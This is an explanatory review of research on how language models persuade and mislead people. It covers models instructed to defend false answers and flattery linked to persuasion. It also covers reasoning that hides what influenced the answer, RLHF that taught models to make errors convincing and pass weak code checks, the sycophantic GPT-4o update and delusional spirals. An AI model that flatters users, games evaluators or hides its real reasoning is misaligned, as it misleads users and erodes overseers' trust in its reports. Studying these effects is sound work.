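People working alone got 70 per cent right, so good advice could raise their accuracy by at most 30 points, while bad advice could lower it by as much as 70. The larger effect of misleading arguments therefore does not show that falsehood is inherently more persuasive.

In a second study, DeepSeek v3 had no reliable overall advantage over the paid human persuaders from the first study. It was more successful only when arguing for wrong answers, by 35 per cent to 28 per cent. This comparison is weaker because the researchers ran the two studies separately instead of randomly assigning people to a human or to DeepSeek.

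Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders remained equally effective throughout. Nearly all of Claude's decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had resisted one of these arguments and remained at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer, the share of Claude's answers they accepted fell from 73 to 61 per cent. Human persuaders saw no such fall.

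This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues, whose participants did not lower their trust unless someone told them the right answers. A likely explanation is that the quiz takers knew more. They could answer 70 per cent of the questions without help, so a persuader who contradicted a confident answer was often wrong, and they could use their own knowledge as feedback. In the other experiments, the researchers had arranged for half of people's confident answers to be wrong. Liu and colleagues also found that the models repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices more than people did, so some quiz takers may have grown tired of the style.

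### How far truth helps

Jones and colleagues found some sign that true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, which would help people resist bad advice without checking it. When they combined their experiments, using only conversations in which the model's record could not affect the comparison, models persuaded people 81 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 per cent when arguing for a falsehood.

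The advantage depended on how confident people were in their original answer. The statistical model estimated it at about one percentage point for people who were 50 per cent confident and 17 points for those who were 90 per cent confident. Most of it came from people who were confident and right, because they were harder to talk out of their answer. This protection is limited because participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

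Conversation also seems to matter. In experiment 3, people without feedback accepted true and false hints about equally often, but in conversation they accepted true answers far more often than false ones. Discussion gives people more chances to expose a false answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models told to defend day 5 abandoned it in 54 per cent of conversations, because a user can expose the error just by asking what happens between day 9 and day 10. Across the experiments, models abandoned a false answer in 8 per cent of conversations and a true one in one of 1,467.

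When Jones and colleagues removed the conversations in which the model gave up, the overall advantage for truth fell just below statistical significance, though its link with confidence remained. They also point out that the true answer was usually the model's default, the one it would have given if simply asked. Models may be more persuasive when they argue for their default answer, whether or not it is true. If so, the advantage for truth would largely disappear on subjects where the default answer is wrong.

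In experiment 4, human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for true answers and 33 per cent when arguing for false ones. The models succeeded 78 and 63 per cent of the time, a smaller difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer that they had themselves judged to be false. The larger difference for humans could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a skilled advocate depends less on having the better case.

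### Is it the story that persuades?

The research on juries suggests that the story form could be responsible, since jurors preferred evidence they heard in story order. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written as continuous prose. The 320 participants judged either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw facts about the case and a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of the 20 cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

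Explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate. People followed the model's prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but more persuasive explanations did not increase this further. The extremely persuasive version seemed slightly less effective, perhaps because some readers found its exaggerated language off-putting. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate model more often did not improve people's results.

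These explanations were narratives only in a loose sense. A paragraph about a student's absences and study time need not have a plot, and it gave readers little to become absorbed in. Marusich and colleagues also describe a closer test by Martens and colleagues, who turned the output of standard tools for explaining AI predictions into narratives. At least 90 per cent of general users found the narratives more convincing than the original output, and they understood the model's reasoning better. But they were no more likely to agree with its decisions. So far, there is only weak evidence that models get their influence from story form.

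Confident wording may also explain part of Claude's advantage. Liu and colleagues counted extreme words such as "absolutely" and "completely" in the quiz chats. Claude used them more than people did, and persuaders who used them more were more successful. None of the other four features they tested alongside these words, including length and emotional tone, showed both patterns. The result fits the effect of "I am sure" in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. But DeepSeek used extreme words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall, so they can't be the whole explanation.

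Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label persuasive techniques in their 3,563 conversations, after checking it against human coders. Flattery was the technique most strongly linked to success. Models that flattered the user in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading her, even after the researchers accounted for whether her opening message had disagreed. At those odds, a success rate of 60 per cent without flattery would correspond to 79 per cent with it.

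This is a correlation, since the flattery wasn't randomly assigned. A model may compliment users more often when they already sound friendly or uncertain, and such users may be easier to persuade anyway. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 flattered people in only 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, yet when it had a good track record it still changed 90 per cent of answers in the final conversation.

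The most direct alternative to the story account is that models persuade people by giving them more information. Hackenburg and colleagues, who studied political persuasion in 2025 and compared models with expert human persuaders in 2026, attribute much of the models' success to the density of factual claims in their messages. Models do supply more material than most people. Claude's side of a quiz chat averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for a human persuader, and GPT-5 used mathematics in 59 per cent of its conversations, compared with 13 per cent for human advisers. However, length did not reliably explain Claude's advantage, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable link between using mathematics and success. Facts may matter more in politics, where people already have opinions and want reasons to change them, than in a quiz where they are partly guessing.

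A claim doesn't have to be true to add to the density. Models assigned a false answer made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations. Even when arguing for the truth, GPT-5 sometimes told users that Mount Everest would stand about 0.15 millimetres high on an Earth the size of a billiard ball. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, Everest is 8.8 kilometres high and the ball measures 57 millimetres, so the right figure is

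57 × 8.8 / 12,700 = 0.04 millimetres.

Anyone can do this sum, but few people will stop to do it in a one- or two-minute conversation. In the first three experiments, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

### Using the same means to correct beliefs

The methods that mislead people can also correct them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted. Liu and colleagues note that the theories ranged from faked moon landings to claims about vaccines. In the paid quiz, Claude also raised people's scores by 12 percentage points when its task was to argue for correct answers.

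This result also suggests that people can respond to evidence. A conspiracy theory is often a good story, and believers may have heard the usual objections many times. But a model can answer the particular evidence that a believer finds convincing, at whatever length she likes. If the answers are accurate, a reasonable person should change her mind. However, a user who can't judge the answers has much the same experience when they are wrong.

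The experiments with deceptive models show what can happen when someone instructs a model to mislead, but they are weaker evidence of how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. An assistant designed to answer correctly makes mistakes on only some questions, and it may express doubt about those answers. But its mistakes may be harder to spot than an assigned falsehood, because the model has not had to defend an answer that contradicts information it has learned.

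### A model's account of its own reasoning

An explanation can support the right answer and still be wrong about how the model reached it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A pupil who copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out a valid proof has given a correct but unfaithful explanation.

For exam questions, Steyvers and colleagues first took the most probable answer from the model's output, then gave that answer back to the model and asked it for an explanation. The model could have written the same explanation even if somebody else had chosen the answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model favoured an answer because the researchers had instructed it to, but the participants read an argument about momentum or probability.

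Participants were poor at telling honest error from deliberate instruction. When they knew an adviser had been wrong four times, they rated the two explanations about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The difference matters because a model that makes honest mistakes about hotels may recommend a bad one at random, while a model instructed to promote a particular chain will keep recommending that chain and giving plausible reasons.

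Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but that working may not reveal to readers what influenced the answer. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to later ones.

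Whether a reader needs to know how a model reached its answer depends on what she wants from the explanation. If the model proves that the sourdough starter is half its final size on day 9, she can check each step, so how the model found the answer doesn't matter. If the model says it recommended a hotel because it is close to the station, she can use a map to check the distance, but not whether distance was the reason for the recommendation.

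## How training comes to favour text that suits human biases

In most of the persuasion experiments, models argued for wrong answers because researchers had told them to. Ordinary chatbots get no such instruction, so if their answers still suit people's biases, the most likely cause is their training. The best-studied case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot might tell a man that he was right to skip his sister's wedding, or give up a correct answer because he doubts it.

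### What each stage of training rewards

A model first learns to predict text. For each passage, the training procedure calculates a loss, a number that it tries to make smaller:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token the model gave a 50 per cent chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a 1 per cent chance adds 4.61. The formula has no term for truth. If people online usually call a friend's poem lovely, the model lowers its loss by predicting "lovely", regardless of the poem's quality. Developers then apply the same formula to example conversations, usually counting only the tokens in the assistant's replies, in a step called supervised fine-tuning.

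In preference training, the model that predicts raters' choices, called a reward model, gives each answer a score r. The usual method, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent probability. The loss for each comparison is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), so fitting the model raises the scores of whatever raters tend to choose.

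The developer then trains the language model to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the answers it produces:

r(answer) − β × log[p_new(answer) / p_old(answer)].

The old probability comes from the model as it was before this step and the new one from the model in training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the old model, and β sets its size. Without it, the model could move towards strange text that happens to score well because the reward model never saw anything like it. (Some developers use a method called direct preference optimisation, which aims at the same balance but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

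### Where a rater's bias enters

Raters' biases enter training through their comparisons of answers, because the reward model learns to predict their choices whether their reasons are good or bad. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human choices. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed more with the user, and worked out which features predicted the choice. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

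A preference of 6 points is slight, but training can enlarge it. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and raters choose the flattering one 56 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a lead of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points. The best solution to the maximisation problem multiplies the old model's odds of giving the flattering answer by e^(0.24/β). If the old model gave each answer half the time, the results are

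β = 1: odds of 1.27 to 1, so 56 per cent flattering answers;

β = 0.1: odds of 11 to 1, so 92 per cent flattering answers.

The model flatters as often as raters prefer flattery if the penalty is strong, and nearly always if it is weak. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, so the rate under a weak penalty is an upper limit for this example. The result also depends heavily on what the model learned earlier, because the formula starts from the old model's odds of flattering. If the old model flattered once in a thousand answers, even an elevenfold increase would leave flattery at about 1 per cent.

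### A toy model of approval

A simple model shows when approval helps accuracy. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one that raters like best. Each answer has a score for truth and a score for style, which covers everything that pleases raters without making the answer more accurate. The two scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters' approval is

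approval = a × truth + b × style.

The highest of 16 scores from such a curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by approval divides this gain according to the weights:

gain in truth = 1.766 × a / √(a² + b²)

gain in style = 1.766 × b / √(a² + b²).

If raters can check the facts and care about both qualities equally, a and b are both 1, and truth and style each rise by 1.25 standard deviations. If they can barely check the facts, a might be 0.2 while b stays at 1, and style then rises by 1.73 standard deviations and truth by only 0.35.

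Truth still rises in the second case, because raters notice it a little and nothing works against it. That changes when the user is mistaken, since the answer she would like is then often the false one. If truth and style have a correlation of ρ, the gain in truth becomes

1.766 × (a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ).

| Situation | a | b | ρ | Change in truth | Change in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
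| Raters can check the facts | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Raters can barely check | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | +0.35 | +1.73 |
| Raters can barely check, and the truth is unwelcome | 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

In the last row, choosing the most popular answer gives lower accuracy than picking one at random. With these weights, this happens whenever the correlation is below −0.2. Under this model, approval training should therefore improve accuracy where raters can tell whether an answer is right, as with a sum in a short calculation. It should reduce accuracy mainly where raters can't tell and people would prefer something else to be true, which may be the case for a verdict on the skipped wedding.

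### Early evidence from real models

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and changed their answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Some deference is reasonable, because a user's doubt is weak evidence of an error, but a model that nearly always gives in does so regardless of how good its first answer was.

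The same team also ran an experiment close to the toy model, using the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Two kinds of sycophancy fell, which fits the finding that raters also value truth. But the selected answers were consistently more sycophantic than those the same reward model picked when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation.

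Sharma and colleagues then had the reward model score responses to common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. In the toy model's terms, the explanation made the truth easier to see. The researchers had picked each false answer as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts, so these percentages describe a hard test rather than everyday conversation.

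In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what people accept from a model before and after this kind of training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model. In one task, a small model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were reading.

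Training on general human preferences raised evaluators' approval rate for the model's answers by 9.4 percentage points but hardly made the answers more accurate. On questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 46.7 per cent of the original model's answers and 70.2 per cent of the trained model's. The trained model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

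A programming task gave a similar result. Evaluators usually tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model wrote more programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on harder inputs, and its code was harder to read. Evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 points, but correctness barely improved.

These experiments are the clearest demonstration that optimising for approval can make errors more convincing without anyone intending it. But the models had only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the evaluators had little time, and the programming reward was deliberately designed to copy their weak checking. Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more of the mistakes.

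### How much comes from preference training?

Newer work suggests that raters are only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. One test counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Another counted how often it sided with the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The third measured how far it protected the user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings or avoiding direct guidance. The table averages the three models' scores.

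| Test | After text prediction | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The early scores are less reliable, because a model that has only learned to continue text often gives malformed answers. But the large rise in the last row comes from imitating example conversations, which the developer chooses.

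This does not rule out a role for raters' preferences. Other models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, and may have passed on some of those preferences. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three models, the answers raters chose matched an internal pattern of activity associated with sycophancy more closely than the answers they rejected. All three models are also small, and larger commercial ones may develop differently.

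Earlier studies often failed to distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Meta, graded how far answers agreed with the user in three public datasets of human preferences and checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In one dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

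Much, but not all, of this preference was for agreement with correct claims. When users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset called Community Alignment, raters from five countries favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims by 2.3 points. How much raters reward flattery seems to depend on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

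Developers also use language models to rate answers, and the written instructions given to these raters can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on instructions that emphasised such values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 36.9 per cent when the instructions emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked the 20 values tested because they expected an effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

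### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the toy model, this would be like raising b while a stays the same. OpenAI concluded in its first statement that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

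OpenAI also had a chance to stop the update before release, when it gave the new version to a small number of users. They seemed to like it, and the results of the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the launch. It released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The update had therefore been selected for approval twice, during training and again before release.

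This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed those instructions on the Sunday night as a quick remedy, so the differences may reflect that change rather than the cause of the flattery.

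### Warmth training

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked both the original and fine-tuned versions questions with known answers.

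The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

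Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm versions mostly kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably not notice the problem.

No raters took part in the warmth training itself, so the loss of accuracy is best described as a side effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that a model learning warmth from human writing also learns to soften the truth. However, the original models had already been through preference training, where raters may have strengthened this link. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, people trusted a warm chatbot somewhat more and thought it more competent. If both results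 hold for the same product, people would trust a warmer version more even though it was less accurate.

### Why users reward it, and what it does to them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people tend to like sycophantic answers, so companies that follow their users' preferences have little reason to remove them. Overall, the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people who had answered the same requests for advice. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the writer in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

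In the most realistic of three experiments on users, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

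Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. They often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A thumbs-up button would record this satisfaction, but not that a user had decided against apologising.

Another experiment varied tone separately from content. A friendly, human-like style did not make people feel more in the right than a neutral one. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not change its effect on their judgement. People's ratings of their adviser were a poor guide to its influence on them, much as with the population questions in Colombatto's study.

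Every participant heard either approval or disapproval, because readers tended to take "neutral" answers as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference between the groups came from sycophancy making people more confident and how much from criticism making them less so. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody knew who had been right, and some participants may have had good reason to stand firm. The experiments with invented quarrels avoid this problem, because a crowd of outsiders had judged one person to be at fault, and the effects there were larger. But participants were only imagining that they were that person. None of the experiments followed anyone for long enough to see whether a friendship suffered.

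### Newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Each model replied to 3,298 messages containing a claim that it should not simply have accepted. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent, and some of the Claude models were close to zero, so a developer can nearly eliminate the behaviour on a test of this kind. The study does not show whether models have steadily improved, because the researchers did not follow each company's models from one version to the next.

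The models were less likely to correct users who sounded unwilling to hear disagreement. They agreed inappropriately with these users 34 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for users who sounded open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph description of the user just before her message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the description and the message. Because the users were invented and each model gave only one reply, these figures measure how sensitive the models are to such descriptions, not how often they flatter real people.

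Scores from different sycophancy tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one such test, cites evidence that a model's score changes substantially when the user phrases a view as a question instead of an assertion. It also notes that researchers usually have another model do the scoring without checking that people would agree with its scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their scoring model, which matched the majority human label on 92 per cent of 299 examples. Some tests also count every validating remark as sycophancy, even when sympathy is appropriate.

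### Selection or design?

Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that training selects for persuasive errors, because they compared the same model before and after training. The GPT-4o update also looks like selection, but the evidence comes from the company's own account. Cheng and colleagues show that users' preferences could drive such selection, but they did not train a model on those preferences. The warmth experiment shows a side effect, and much of what Yang and colleagues found in the early stages of training may be a side effect too.

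None of these findings shows that a developer set out to exploit a bias. When OpenAI released the update, its published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted. That is a serious criticism of OpenAI's control over its model, but it doesn't suggest that the company intended the result.

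Deliberate exploitation seems more likely in companion apps, which depend on users' attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues note that services such as Replika and Character.ai explicitly design their models for friendship and romantic intimacy. This shows that the companies intend their models to seem human, but giving people company they have asked for isn't manipulation by itself. It becomes manipulation if the app uses the attachment against users' wishes, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving.

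Suppose a woman types that she is going to bed, and her companion chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her. The reply could be a side effect of training on love stories, whose characters say such things. The developer could have rewarded longer conversations, so that training favoured replies like this one. Or the developer could have instructed the chatbot to keep users from leaving. The reply would read the same in each case, so she can't tell from it alone which explanation is right.

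Developers can fairly reply that they train for more than approval. They reward correct solutions in mathematics and programming, and they write rules against flattery. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to steer its models away from sycophancy by refining their training and instructions. The low sycophancy scores of some recent models suggest that such efforts can work. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, since people who rely on a chatbot for work need it to be right.

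But rewarding accuracy on some tasks does not necessarily reduce sycophancy on others. After preference training, OLMo 3 went through a further stage that rewarded answers that software could check, and its tendency to side with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points, the largest increase at any stage for that model on that test. Software cannot check the answer to a question such as whether a man should have gone to his sister's wedding, so developers depend on human or automated judges who can recognise an unwelcome answer as a good one, and on tests that measure whether the model gives it. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its review of new models and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

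## False beliefs that grow over long conversations

A single flattering answer from a chatbot can leave a man more certain that he was right to skip his sister's wedding. Over weeks of conversation, repeated agreement may turn a faint suspicion into a firm belief, because people's tendencies to see patterns, trust stories and attribute minds to chatbots can reinforce one another.

Suppose a man sees the number 417 on a bus, a receipt and a hotel door in one week, and asks a chatbot what it means. The chatbot connects it to the day he changed jobs, 17 April, which Americans write as 4/17. The next day he asks why the number has come back now, and the chatbot builds a story in which the new job was a wrong turn and the number appears whenever he gets close to the right path. Every later sighting fits the story. The idea that the number means something came from him, and the model was continuing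 a conversation that already contained it. Its agreement still feels like a second opinion if he thinks of the chatbot as a well-read outsider who has considered his idea.

### What five agreements are worth

He might start out 1 per cent sure that the number is a message, which is odds of 1 to 99. If he assumes the chatbot is three times as likely to agree when the idea is true as when it is false, each agreement triples his odds.

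| Agreements so far | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

His arithmetic is correct, but his likelihood ratio of three may be wrong. If the chatbot would agree whether or not the idea is true, the ratio is 1, so its agreement is no evidence and his probability should still be 1 per cent. If it agrees with 90 per cent of true ideas and 80 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 1.125, and five agreements raise his probability only to 1.8 per cent.

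Even if the first agreement deserved a ratio of three, the next four might add nothing. The model continues a text that includes its own earlier replies, so it may agree on Thursday because it agreed on Monday. In that case all five agreements count as one, and his belief should be 3 per cent. A friend's agreement on Thursday could add some evidence, because the friend might have thought about the idea since Monday or noticed that he wasn't sleeping.

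### An ideal reasoner and a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined how far this mistake can lead someone who otherwise reasons perfectly. They simulated conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation vaccines are safe, and the user starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that they are. Each round has four steps.

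1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
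4. She revises her belief exactly as far as the reply would warrant if it were impartial.

Each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" when she became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. That happens once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12, since 1.5¹² is about 130. With a chatbot that is always impartial, the chance of ever getting there is

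(0.4/0.6)¹² = 0.008,

or under 1 per cent.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were reliably more common than with the impartial chatbot even when only 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the falsehood, while the rest became convinced of the truth with no better evidence. A chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals.

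Restricting the chatbot to real evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which fact to mention. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence points that way. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, whereas an impartial report would support her 40 per cent of the time.

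Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. She spiralled much less often, but when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, she quickly noticed the flattery and discounted it. Real users may do worse, since transcripts show that two men whose cases were in the news came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

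The informed user's risk has to be small. If she is right about how the chatbot might behave, the claims she is 99 per cent sure of should be false only about 1 per cent of the time. If she starts from 50 per cent, she can become 99 per cent sure of something false in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the large effects occur in users who reason perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. That is much the same mistake as the man's factor of three.

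The simulation also leaves out most of life, including the doctors and newspapers that might correct the user. But she mentions a suspicion she thinks is 1 per cent likely to be true only about once in a hundred rounds, whereas a frightened person may bring it up every night and give the chatbot many more chances to agree. The results show that sycophancy can produce such spirals in principle, but we need evidence from real users to find out whether it does.

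### A case, and what doctors can infer from it

Newspapers call the phenomenon "AI psychosis". Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is broader and can include hallucinations and disorganised thought. Many of the reported cases involve delusions without clear signs of other psychotic symptoms, and some researchers prefer the term "AI delusions".

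*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The doctors attributed his manic episode with psychotic features to substance use. They had excerpts from his conversations with a chatbot, which appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

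The excerpts make this better evidence than a story reconstructed from memory, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Drugs can cause mania and delusions by themselves. The chatbot may have made the episode worse, prolonged it or made him less willing to accept treatment, or it may have made no difference. In other cases, too, it can be unclear whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first. Someone who is becoming manic often sleeps little and talks a great deal, so typing to a chatbot until dawn may be an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause.

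Collecting more cases doesn't solve this problem if people report them because a chatbot was involved. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had collected almost 300 cases by late 2025. Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. We can't tell from either number how often delusions develop in similar people who don't use chatbots.

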